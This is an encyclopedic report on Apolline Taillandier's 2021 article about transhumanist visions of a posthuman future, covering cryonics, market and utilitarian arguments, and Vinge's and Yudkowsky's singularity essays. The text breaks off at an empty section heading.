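# Apolline Taillandier's "Staring into the Singularity" article on transhumanist stories of the future

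## The article and the journal project it was written for

Apolline Taillandier's *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) is an article on the history of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Taillandier, a historian of political thought, asks how transhumanists since the 1960s have imagined present-day humans giving way to something beyond them, and what they expected to cause this change. Her sources are mostly American. *History and Theory*, a journal for the philosophy of history, published the article on 9 June 2021 (volume 60, number 2, pages 215–233) in its Historical Futures series, and she uses some of the same vocabulary as the series.

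This account is based on the article's abstract, Taillandier's other writings and related works, not on the article's full text. Taillandier names no individual transhumanist in the abstract, so the choice of any particular writer as an example is this report's interpretation, not hers.

Taillandier came to the subject through political theory. According to Taillandier's CV (2024), she wrote a master's thesis at Sciences Po in Paris on how transhumanists justify eugenics, then did a doctorate there under Jenny Andersson, a historian of futurology. Sciences Po awarded the doctorate eight days before the article came out. Taillandier's doctoral thesis, *In the Name of Posthumanity* (2021), connects the postwar history of British and American liberal thought with the history of Cold War science, and the article is clearly part of the same research. She has since held research posts at Cambridge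 and Bonn and has been turning the thesis into a book. Duncan Bell, a Cambridge political theorist, sat on her thesis committee and later wrote with her. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) is a history of transhumanist ideas about world order since the First World War.

### Transhumanism and the posthuman

Transhumanists want to use genetic engineering, drugs, computing and other technologies to extend human life and abilities far past their present limits. This ambition predates the movement, and Bell and Taillandier begin with two socialists in interwar Britain, the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal, who thought humanity had to abolish capitalism on the way to remaking its own biology. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, credits the biologist Julian Huxley with coining the word in a 1957 essay; Bell and Taillandier write only that Huxley popularised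 it. A movement took shape in California in the 1980s, and by then the politics had changed. Bell and Taillandier describe a shift from socialism to liberalism during and after the Cold War, as the centre moved from Britain to the United States. They use "liberalism" broadly, for anyone who puts individual liberty first and accepts a capitalist economy, from social democrats to libertarians. Readers who take the word to mean the moderate left will misread the 2021 article.

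Transhumanists, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, use "posthuman" to mean a being or condition with capacities far beyond those of present humans. Some scholars in the humanities use the term in another sense. Critical posthumanists such as Rosi Braidotti want to abandon the idea of the human as master of nature and measure of everything, which doesn't require creating a new species. Taillandier (2019), in *Lectures et langages du transhumanisme*, contrasts their critique of human-centred thinking with the transhumanist aim of increasing human power and control over the world. The posthuman futures discussed in the 2021 article are transhumanist.

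Taillandier concentrates on three technologies. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The kind of nanotechnology that interests transhumanists builds things atom by atom or molecule by molecule. Artificial superintelligence is machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Many transhumanists expect it to bring on the singularity of the article's title, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways no one can predict.

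### Reading texts in context

Taillandier describes her method as contextual analysis. She calls the approach of her doctoral thesis "contextualist", the usual label for the British historian Quentin Skinner's way of working, though the abstract does not mention him. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, also published in *History and Theory*, Skinner (1969) rejected the views that the text alone is enough to understand a work of philosophy or literature and that the author's social circumstances explain it. In a later essay, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, he draws on the philosophers Wittgenstein and J.L. Austin to argue that understanding a serious utterance takes more than knowing what its words mean. A writer who puts forward an argument is also doing something with it, such as attacking a rival or giving an old word a new use. The historian has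 to know which disputes were going on at the time to find out what the writer was doing. Some literary theorists objected in the early 1970s that the text remains the best guide to an author's intentions, and that a separate study of context adds nothing to it.

A contextual historian reading Robert Ettinger, the American physics teacher who started cryonics, sets aside the engineer's question of whether anyone could revive a frozen body. The historian is more interested in a remark that Farman reports from Ettinger's second book, first published in 1972, which groups "Eastern Communism and Western humanism" together as secular religions, the flakiest varieties of an old insanity. This was a political claim to make in the middle of the Cold War. It can be read as an attempt to place the conquest of death outside both camps, and a historian can then ask who else was making such attempts, and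 against whom. This method therefore doesn't help readers judge whether the forecasts are sound, and nothing in Taillandier's abstract depends on whether they are.

### The Historical Futures project

The series for which Taillandier wrote opened in March 2021 with *Historical Futures*, an article by its two editors, the historical theorists Zoltán Boldizsár Simon and Marek Tamm. Simon and Tamm (2021) compared the format to a television series. Contributions would appear issue by issue with no fixed end, and the editors would look for a pattern afterwards. They planned for two years, but the project ran into a fourth, as ICHTH's *Concluding the "Historical Futures" project in History and Theory* (2024) records, and produced twelve articles between the opening and closing pieces. In the closing piece, *The Opening of Historical Futures* (2024), Simon and Tamm argue that the future is more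 open than ever. The contributors chose their own topics, and History and Theory's *Historical Futures* page lists articles on extinction, fossils, algorithmic prediction and precision medicine, among others. Taillandier's article was one of the first two contributions, so its first readers could compare it with little besides the editors' programme.

Simon and Tamm use "historical future" to mean a way of getting from the past, as some group understands it, to a future which that group expects. Their formal definition refers to a "plurality of transitional relations" that link "apprehensions of the past" with the futures people anticipate. They write "apprehensions" rather than "knowledge" to include groups whose picture of the past no professional historian would accept. People who look after heritage sites, for example, may act on a version of the past that the archives do not support,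 and still have a definite future in mind. "Transitional" refers to the main object of study, how people expect to get from that past to that future. "Plurality" means that many such relations exist side by side. In an interview, Review of Democracy's *Taming the Anthropocene* (2023), Simon described this plurality as the basis of the whole project. He said that a society contains several ways of relating past and future, some of them fading and some contradicting others. The editors differ here from the French historian François Hartog, who characterises each period by whichever of past, present and future dominates the other two.

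Simon and Tamm proposed that contributors study three things. The first is the kind of transition. Progress, emancipation and revolution are familiar kinds, and the newer ones they list include exponential technological growth, the singularity, and the tipping points of climate science. The second is anticipatory practices, the activities through which people foresee a future, help make it, or take it for granted. Financial markets are an example, since traders who buy and sell claims on the future also help shape it. Another is "visioneering", the historian W. Patrick McCray's word for scientists designing a radically different future, doing research towards it and building public support.

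The last item is what the editors call registers, scales on which a researcher can place any imagined future: short-term to long-term, small to large, catastrophic to redemptive, and uncertain to settled in advance. The editors put transhumanist futures towards the redemptive end, "at least in their self-conception", but critics of transhumanism often place the same futures near the catastrophic end.

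In the opening article, Simon and Tamm's boldest claim is that since the middle of the twentieth century people have begun to imagine "disconnective" futures, which do not grow out of the past at all. Emancipation, by contrast, is a connective future, because its campaigners can point to groups that have already won their rights and expect others to follow. The editors' example of a disconnective future is nanotechnology. They quote the literary scholar Colin Milburn's suggestion that if engineers could program matter as they program software, they could remake the world at will, and the future would differ from the present beyond all measure. No earlier invention can count as a first step toward such a future. Simon and Tamm add that a disconnective future still bears some relation to the past and can be compared with it. The keywords for Taillandier's article include "connective and disconnective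 futures", so she evidently wrote with this contrast in mind.

### Koselleck's two categories

The editors built their vocabulary partly from the work of the German historian Reinhart Koselleck and partly against it. In *Futures Past*, first published in German in 1979, Koselleck (2004) holds that any history depends on a "space of experience" and a "horizon of expectation". Experience is the past that is still present to people, through their own memories and what earlier generations and institutions have handed on. It resembles a space because layers from many periods lie together in it, in no order. Expectation is the future as it is present in people's hopes, fears, plans and calculations. Koselleck explains the word "horizon" with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already visible on the horizon. A listener looks the word up and finds that it means an apparent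 line that retreats as one approaches it.

Experience and expectation work together. When the minister Turgot pressed reforms on Louis XVI, he knew from the execution of Charles I in England, more than a century earlier, what to fear for the French king. Koselleck's historical thesis is that the balance between experience and expectation changes. His example in *The Temporalisation of Concepts* is democracy. For Aristotle it was one of a small, fixed set of constitutions, and anyone who knew how such constitutions had behaved could forecast how they would behave again. By the end of the eighteenth century, democracy had become a goal that no past state had reached and that people had a duty to approach. Experience and expectation, in Koselleck's words, "drift apart". Political words ending in "-ism" belong to the same change, because they raise the highest expectations where there is least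 experience to go on. Liberalism is one of them, and in *Futures Past* Koselleck quotes a German text in which it advances at the same pace as time itself. This is an obvious starting point for a study, such as Taillandier's, of what became of liberal ideas about the future.

Simon and Tamm accept all this for the futures inherited from Western modernity, but think that it fails for the newer ones. Koselleck had already described a gap between experience and expectation, so their objection depends on who would live in the newer futures. A nineteenth-century democrat or socialist expected an unprecedented society, but one of human beings, who would bring it about by their own planning. Simon and Tamm are thinking of futures with machine superintelligence or computer emulations of brains, in which even "we" may be made of different stuff. They argue that modern historical thinking, whose furthest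 horizon was the improvement of human society, cannot accommodate such futures.

Koselleck could reply that anyone who expects a superintelligence does so today, and on the basis of some experience, if only of computers. He also meant the two categories to state the conditions for any history, whatever its content: "No expectation without experience". This seems right as a defence of the categories, but it does not answer the editors' historical point that past experience gives our expectations of some of these futures almost no content.

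### Taillandier's thesis

Simon and Tamm give transhumanism as an example of a disconnective future, but Taillandier finds more continuity in it than one would expect from their contrast. She argues that transhumanists imagine the arrival of posthumanity as a transition in which some things carry on and others change radically. They do so in three ways, which she labels Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. These differ over historical agency, meaning whether free individuals, markets or the rational adding-up of everyone's long-term interests bring the change about. She considers all three liberal, and explains them as attempts to think about unprecedented change with ideas from the postwar decades, when liberals were reworking their picture of the future after a crisis. "Unprecedented" is Simon's term for change that nobody can understand as a further stage of past development. Taillandier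 concludes that telling stories about an unprecedented future requires several kinds of political time.

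## Three pictures of a posthuman future

In her abstract, Taillandier lists three technologies, three futures and three conceptions of agency without stating which go together. If the lists follow the same order, cryonics goes with the Promethean future and the liberty of "the technologized self", nanotechnology with the spontaneous future and the market, and superintelligence with the scalar future and the adding-up of interests. This inference is fairly safe for the futures and conceptions of agency, since admirers of markets commonly describe them as a "spontaneous order". The technologies fit less closely. In the table, the column on what changes is an interpretation.

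| Future | What changes | What brings the change about | Liberal idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promethean | A person's own body and mind | Individuals who use technology on themselves | Unlimited liberty over oneself |
| Spontaneous | Technology, society and in time the species, in ways nobody planned | Many separate decisions, coordinated by prices | The market as a way of using scattered knowledge |
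| Scalar | The total good that humanity and its descendants achieve | Reasoning about everyone's interests, far into the future | Equal weight for each individual's interests |

### Promethean: liberty over one's own body

In Greek myth, Zeus punished Prometheus for stealing his fire and giving it to humans. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) cites the story as an example of the ancient worry about hubris, the idea that some ambitions are off limits. On this reading, people reach a Promethean future by refusing such limits, beginning with those of their own bodies.

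According to the Cryonics Society, Robert Ettinger privately printed a short version of his case for cryonics in 1962, and Doubleday published the full book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, two years later. The jacket of the 1965 British edition summarizes his argument. Doctors can now cure many diseases that killed people fifty or a hundred years ago, and later doctors will be able to repair still more, including the damage that freezing does to cells. A frozen body therefore has a better chance of revival than a buried one. The argument needs only a small chance of revival, because burial offers none, but the jacket goes much further and calls the necessary progress in surgery inevitable.

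Ettinger wanted to improve people as well as cure them, and in a passage that Vice quotes, he promises that the frozen will wake "enlarged and improved". In *Man into Superman* (1972), he wrote of a "discontinuity in history" between humanity and transhumanity. Libertarians took notice early. Reason's review, also called *Man Into Superman*, treats the subject as a matter of choice. It describes old age as a curable disease and holds that once doctors have cured it, people may live as long as they please.

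Ettinger still fits the Promethean picture awkwardly, because his hero is frozen during the decisive period. Lepore (2010), in *The Iceman*, a profile of him in old age, reports that he expected scientists to thaw him in fifty to two hundred years and make him "young and strong and tireless". Other people would have to keep him frozen until then, and others would transform him, so the liberty he has is the liberty to bet that they will succeed. One man Lepore met made up half the full-time staff of Ettinger's Cryonics Institute.

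Max More fits the type better. He and Tom W. Bell launched extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism, in 1988. It takes its name from "extropy", which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines as a measure of intelligence, vitality, opportunity and growth, among other things. The Observer (1995) describes More as the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company, so he had a personal stake in Ettinger's idea. He told the paper, "No mysteries are sacrosanct, no limits unquestionable." Bell and Taillandier quote his description of extropianism as "a politics of individual behaviour" and report that he thought every natural, moral or religious limit on self-transformation illegitimate.

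In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) accepts one limit on this liberty, that people must not interfere with anyone else's chosen path of development. He wants governments to repeal laws against experimenting with transformative technologies, starting with the abolition of the US Food and Drug Administration, and he hopes for a constitutional guarantee of the freedom to modify oneself. He derives all this from self-ownership, a right to one's own life, thought and way of living that he considers the basis of every other property right. The liberty is therefore unlimited only in what people may do to themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the genetic design of children should be left entirely to their parents, because a child is another person.

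### Spontaneous: the market and scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek worked out the main argument behind the spontaneous future decades before there was a transhumanist movement. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no single mind ever has all the knowledge needed to find the best use of a society's resources. If one mind knew everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every way of using them, finding the best allocation would be a problem of pure logic. But this knowledge exists only in scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces, and much of it is not scientific. A shipper, for instance, earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers would otherwise sail half empty.

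Hayek argues that it would not be enough for the shipper to report this to a planning office, because planners work with statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. Those differences may be just what matters for a decision. Circumstances also change from day to day. The decision should therefore stay with the "man on the spot". This leaves a second difficulty, because he knows his own surroundings but very little about the rest of the economy.

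Prices supply the information he lacks. If a source of tin fails, or someone discovers a profitable new use for it, tin becomes more expensive. Manufacturers use less of it or turn to substitutes, which become more expensive too, and producers elsewhere start to fill the gap. Hardly any of these people know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He grants that their adjustments are never perfect, and claims only that no one has yet designed an alternative that leaves individuals as free to choose their pursuits and use what they know.

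In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) applied this reasoning to software. Mark Miller worked at a Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the leading advocate of nanotechnology. In their account, programmers had repeated the history of economic planning on a small scale. One programmer could manage the first programs. As programs grew, one part would alter data that another relied on, so programmers divided code into "objects" whose contents no other object can access directly. Miller and Drexler thought computer science had in this way reinvented property rights.

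Memory and processor time, however, were still under central control. Miller and Drexler proposed that objects should buy them. The owner of a machine would charge each object for what it used, the object would pass the cost on to whatever it served, perhaps with a royalty, and the final user would pay. An object would then need to follow only one simple rule, which is to produce something when its price exceeds the cost of the inputs. Miller and Drexler did not want markets everywhere. The economist Ronald Coase had asked why firms exist if markets work so well, and the usual answer is that bargaining has costs. They expected small objects to form "firms" for the same reason. They also conceded that an analogy with human markets proves little, since human traders are intelligent and the objects would be simple.

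Little of this is about posthumans. The connection is the size of the systems they had in mind. They expected nanotechnology to produce desktop machines more powerful than a billion mainframes of the 1980s, and they thought markets could create order in such systems beyond anything an individual could plan or understand.

More made the connection explicit in *Order Without Orderers*, where he defines a spontaneous order as one that nobody designed, though someone may have set up the conditions for it. His examples include languages, living organisms and markets. He thinks that transhumanists should treat the value of such orders as a constraint on how they pursue their goals. He argues against H.G. Wells, who imagined a world run centrally by scientific experts. If governments cannot plan an industry, More argues, they will do no better at planning the development of a new kind of being.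 He wants people to experiment on themselves in many different ways, because some will discover things that nobody would otherwise have looked for, and a free market gives them a reason to share what they find. He expected gradual change, with stronger skulls, synthetic organs and extra memory in a roughly human body, and stranger bodies only later, in distant space habitats. He also thought that Miller and Drexler's markets could coordinate the many small agents of an artificial mind.

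This relies more heavily on Hayek's argument than Hayek did. Prices help the manufacturers who economise on tin to pursue their own goals, but More's self-transformers can change their goals as well. A market may be very good at giving people what they want without protecting them from coming to want something worse.

### Scalar: adding up the long term

"Scalar" suggests both great size and measurement on a single scale, and Bostrom's best-known calculation involves both. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asks how much good is lost for every moment humanity delays settling the universe. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, the resources around each star might power a computer performing 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. That allows 10²⁵ simulated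 people per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, so if a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has some 3.2 billion seconds, so the correct figure is nearer 3 × 10²⁸, and his later "more than 10²⁹" is about three times too high. For readers who don't believe in simulated people, he repeats the estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star and gets more than 10¹³ lives per second, which is arithmetically correct. As he remarks, it matters only that the numbers are huge.

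Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because humanity might never settle the universe at all. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years.

He doesn't show the calculation. Let *p* be the chance that settlement ever happens and *T* the number of years it could last, and assume it produces the same amount of good each year. The expected good is then proportional to *p* × *T*. If waiting *d* years raises the chance by one percentage point, the wait breaks even when (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, which gives *d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01). Since *p* + 0.01 can't exceed 1, *d* is at least a hundredth of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the break-even delay is at least ten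 million years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by as little as one in a hundred million.

Bostrom's conclusion requires him to assume that future lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare matters no less because many others exist, and that the present has no priority over the future. He can accept these assumptions without accepting all of utilitarianism. He adds that the conclusion would survive some forms of discounting future goods, but a constant discount rate would overturn it. At one per cent a year, and with at least an even chance of settlement, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of one or two years instead of ten million. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on counting people in the remote future as fully as people today, which many philosophers defend but which is a moral premise rather than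 an astronomical finding.

This is a pure form of the rational aggregation of interests. Each individual counts equally, as liberals want, but almost all of them are merely possible. They cannot buy, sell, vote or object, so someone alive now has to reason on their behalf. More would have rejected such a calculation. In a post to the Extropians' mailing list, More (1996) wrote that he saw no way to determine a good result except through the free choices of individuals contracting with one another.

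The paper also shows where scalar and Promethean aims diverge. Bostrom considers utilitarians who care only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. They have a strong reason to want speed, since some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled universe if the technology comes in time. They must weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age, whereas a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should choose safety whenever speed and safety conflict. Ettinger's readers face the same trade-off as the first group. Cryonics, if it worked, would ease that trade-off, because a frozen person could wait for the technology.

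Superintelligence hardly appears here. Bostrom mentions a singularity only as one way in which living people might survive long enough to benefit, citing the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The vast computers in his estimate depend on nanotechnology, which would belong to the spontaneous future if Taillandier's lists are matched in order. The match is closer in his later work, where, as Bell and Taillandier describe it, a superintelligent system might itself aggregate human values.

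### Thinkers, texts or arguments

More fits both the Promethean and the spontaneous type within a single essay. The two positions rest on different reasons, though they are easy to confuse because a market coordinates free individuals. If a planner could gather everyone's knowledge, Hayek's case against central planning would fail, but a right of self-ownership would be unaffected. Conversely, Miller and Drexler wanted property and prices for software objects purely because of what markets do with information, while observing that "there is no moral argument" for the freedom or dignity of simple programs.

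The Extropians also found that they could separate the two ideas. In September 1996 More decided to drop Spontaneous Order from the Extropian Principles, in a message quoted by Jeff Dee (1996), a newcomer to the mailing list. More had first meant to replace it with Self-Ownership, but in a 1997 message he expected to keep both principles, perhaps renaming Spontaneous Order, the market principle, "Self-Organization".

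The sharpest conflict is between scalar and spontaneous thinking. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a world of uploads, human minds running on computers, that compete for work. Uploads that buy specialised modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making outcompete those that keep doing their own thinking. The result may be immense wealth with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but competition eliminates play, friendship, art and everything else they might have done for its own sake. Bostrom argues that the past record of evolution does not entitle us to rule out either outcome, though he does not predict either.

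An admirer of markets would say that people who value leisure can pay for it. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this is enough:

- Property rights may fail. Beings that do nothing but compete could rob the others, or claim the parts of space that nobody yet owns.
- Values may drift. If a few leisure-loving people or their descendants turn into pure competitors in each generation, and fewer turn back, the type disappears.
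- The survival of such people is a public good. A million individuals may all want it, but each can see that a single contribution makes no difference, and so none of them pays.

He would have an authority with no outside competitors tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise the kinds of minds he wants to preserve.

More had already conceded part of this. In another 1996 post, he wrote that spontaneous orders are not all good from an extropian point of view, and that planned orders have a major place within them. But the public-good problem threatens his claim that only free contracts reveal what is good. In Bostrom's example, every contract is free, yet all the parties agree that the result is worse. More could reasonably answer that a world authority with power over evolution is the greater danger, but that is a different argument from the one about knowledge.

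Bostrom is not always a scalar writer. His *Letter from Utopia* (2010) is a message from a possible future self to a single human reader, describing posthuman life so "that you may choose it for yourself", which is close to Ettinger. Sorting thinkers into the three types would therefore misplace both More and Bostrom, and sorting texts would misplace *Order Without Orderers*. The types work best for sorting arguments, meaning the reasons a writer gives at a particular point for expecting or wanting a posthuman future. This also fits Taillandier's wording, since she distinguishes "conceptualizations" in the abstract and calls the ideas of agency behind them "partly conflicting". In a companion chapter, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she divides posthuman imaginaries differently, into libertarian, liberal and conservative. Both schemes can be useful if they sort ideas, but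 it would be odd for the same few people to form two different sets of camps.

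## Continuity and rupture in transhumanist time

Taillandier's claim that the transition to posthumanity involves "both continuity and radical change" applies to all three kinds of future. Almost any historical change fits that description, since something always survives. The claim becomes interesting if what continues also causes the break. Two texts from the 1990s show how that could happen, and Taillandier took her title from the later one.

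### Vinge's opaque wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) observed that computer hardware had improved for decades along "an amazingly steady curve". Largely on this basis, he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising something similar for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

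Up to this point, Vinge's argument is ordinary forecasting. The break comes once a greater-than-human intelligence does the research. Progress then speeds up, and Vinge saw no reason why it would not include the creation of still more intelligent successors, each sooner than the last. At that point "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" within decades.

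Vinge also asked what people should expect to see if no singularity were coming. Perhaps single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In Vinge's scheme, continuing the trend leads to the singularity, so human history goes on undisturbed only if the trend stops. This is the clearest sense in which a transition can be both continuous and a rupture.

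Vinge also had a precedent for the break. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans run experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman intelligence would be another jump of that kind. The comparison places the singularity in a longer series but does little to describe what comes afterwards, and Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies" to offer about the months after it.

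He was also divided on what people can do about the singularity. He argued that if it can happen, it will, because a government that banned the research would only let someone else get there first. But he thought people could still choose the starting conditions, as someone might choose where to set off an avalanche. He urged more work on "intelligence amplification", meaning computers and networks that make their human users more capable, and suggested letting mixed teams of humans and machines enter chess tournaments. He believed such amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it. If superhuman beings emerged this way, it would be hard to say where the break falls, because they would have developed from present-day people in small steps.

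### Yudkowsky's series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, was a teenager on the Extropians' mailing list when he published "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. In *Sites*, the message announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) promised to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. The essay is no longer on his website, but Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied out its opening, a calculation.

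Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, a loose version of Moore's law (strictly an observation about the number of transistors on a chip). Those are two years of work by researchers. Now let AIs as capable as humans take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, but afterwards they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

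2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten, the AIs run about a thousand times faster than at the start, and roughly a day and a half remains before the end of the fourth year. Infinitely many doublings fit in before then, so speed grows without bound as that point approaches, which mathematicians call a singularity. If speed rose smoothly instead of jumping at the end of each step, the singularity would come sooner, after 2/ln 2 or about 2.9 years.

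Ordinary exponential growth has no such date. Something that doubles every two calendar years becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given day, and no part of the curve is more of a turning point than another. Simon and Tamm therefore treat exponential change and the singularity as separate kinds of transition. They cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who considers exponential growth a feature of every evolutionary process. Yudkowsky's curve adds feedback to Kurzweil's, since the speed of the computers sets the speed of the researchers who improve them.

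The same process is a steady trend or a rupture depending on whose time one measures. For the AIs, every doubling takes two years, as it did for the human engineers before them, and Moore's law continues without end. The doublings come to an end only on the human calendar.

Yudkowsky's dates are at least consistent. In an email from the same month, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and current computers at 10¹², with a doubling time of eighteen months. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes nearly seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years, so computers reach parity in late 2021. The series then adds three years instead of four, and so ends close to the "approximately 2025" that he gave for the singularity. The essay's opening gives 2021, which fits the year of parity better than the end of the series.

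The assumptions are much weaker than the arithmetic. The economist Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, objected on the mailing list that computer power "does not equal smartness" and that everything depends on how quickly the task of getting smarter becomes harder. In Yudkowsky's own series, if each doubling requires *r* times as much thinking as the one before, the waits are 2 years, 2(*r*/2), 2(*r*/2)² and so on. As long as *r* is less than 2, they add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years. With *r* at 1.5, the singularity arrives after eight years. With *r* at exactly 2, each doubling takes two calendar years and there is no singularity. Whether there is a break in history therefore depends on *r*, and we cannot infer its value for machines doing their own research from the past record of Moore's law.

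Yudkowsky called the arguments behind the calculation "totally implausible" in the email that set them out. In 1998 he wrote that the passage only illustrated explosive growth, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still thought the calculation too pessimistic, partly because it counted gains in speed but not in intelligence.

That omission matters for the question of rupture, because a mind that is only faster may still be comprehensible. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering minds of a different quality. In a post that quotes the essay, Yudkowsky tried to describe such a difference by defining a "Perceptual Transcend", a step after which everything a mind could previously work out becomes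 obvious to it. He said he had invented the idea in "maybe thirty seconds". One such step from now, a mind would take in all human knowledge at once, as people now take in a picture. Some continuity remains, since the most complex thoughts of one generation become the simple building blocks of the next.

Both writers use the trend to estimate roughly when the singularity will come, but their claim that it is unpredictable depends on a further premise, that lesser minds cannot foresee what greater ones will do. Later writers separated the two ideas. LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, has a page distinguishing an "Accelerating Change" school, whose members extend curves to find out what engineers will be able to build, from Vinge's "Event Horizon" school, which holds that forecasters must be at least as smart as whatever they are forecasting. Anyone who accepts both views needs to explain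 how they fit together, because the more the curves reveal about the world after the singularity, the less unpredictable that world is. Yudkowsky now writes that the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, and that everything he produced up to 2002 is obsolete.

### Simon's case against continuity

Simon, one of the two editors of the Historical Futures series, had already argued for a sharper break than Taillandier's. In a post for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Simon observes that transhumanists like to present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. Bostrom traces the movement to rational humanism, and More keeps the belief in progress while dropping the idea that it is inevitable. Simon considers this family history a way of gaining legitimacy, and thinks that the movement's aims contradict it. Together with two articles he published in 2018, the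 argument runs as follows:

1. Enlightenment thinkers understood progress as the gradual fulfilment of a potential that humanity already had.
2. A story of this kind needs a subject that stays the same underneath all the changes, and that subject was humanity.
3. Transhumanists want something better *than* the human condition, where the Enlightenment wanted a betterment *of* it.
4. A posthuman future therefore cannot be a later chapter of the same story. It would be unprecedented change, which comes as a sudden event and "defies story form".

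Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, relies on Kant for the first premise. Kant held that human capacities develop fully only in the species as a whole, under a perfect political constitution. Simon finds the same structure in Hegel and Marx. Condorcet fits less well, since Simon quotes his claim that human perfectibility is "absolutely indefinite" and will end only with the globe itself, which doesn't sound like a potential with known contents. Simon could fall back on the second premise here, because for Condorcet it is still humanity that improves.

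Simon's evidence for the third premise is thin. He compares two definitions in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, and assigns the first, "fundamentally improving the human condition", to the Enlightenment and the second, overcoming "fundamental human limitations", to something new. But the first definition also includes eliminating ageing, which is as fundamental a limitation as any. Vinge's claim that "the human era will be ended" shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence would have been better evidence.

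Vinge also poses a problem for the last step, because he does tell a story. Its subject is intelligence, which passes from natural selection to human thought and then to machines. Humanity is one stage in that story, so the story can continue without it. Simon could draw a good answer from *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* (2018). The modern stories he has in mind led to an outcome that people could recognise and work towards. Marxists could believe in communism because their history pointed to it, and the prospect of communism gave them a reason to act. Vinge's story leads to an outcome that, by his own account, nobody can describe.

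In the same article, Simon says that people who act on unprecedented futures now do so to avoid the worst, whereas earlier generations tried to bring about the best. The young Yudkowsky is a counterexample. According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), an early version of his essay called reaching the singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life" and left any later problems to the smarter beings. He now fits Simon's pattern. He still expects a break, but in a 2025 book with Nate Soares he argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, and he wants governments to prevent it through a worldwide moratorium.

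### Whether Simon and Taillandier disagree

Taillandier considers several "political temporalities" necessary for stories about unprecedented futures. By this she most likely means different ways of relating past, present and future, each with its own implications for what people should do. Her conclusion appears to contradict Simon's view that such futures do not fit into stories at all, but by a story he means a single line of development with one subject from beginning to end. Vinge's paper instead combines the steady improvement of hardware, a race between rival powers in which nobody can risk pausing, the very slow course of evolution, and a date beyond which he has only analogies. Both scholars could cite it as support, since Vinge evidently found one timeline insufficient and used several.

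Simon and Taillandier's real disagreement is over how to treat transhumanists' claims of continuity with earlier thinkers. Simon discounts these claims as a bid for respectability. A contextual historian cannot, because claiming ancestors was part of what these writers were doing and may have shaped the futures they went on to imagine. Simon is right that a movement's claimed ancestry does not prove where it is heading. But Taillandier asks how transhumanists have conceived of the transition, and the ancestry they claim is part of the evidence.

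By 2021, Simon's view had moved closer to Taillandier's. He and Tamm wrote in their opening article that disconnective futures revive older ones and interact with them in complicated ways. They drew on the historian Helge Jordheim, who holds that even modern historical time always contained several temporalities. Taillandier's thesis fits their programme, but not Simon's earlier claim that transhumanism has "not much to do with history".

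### Gangl's objection

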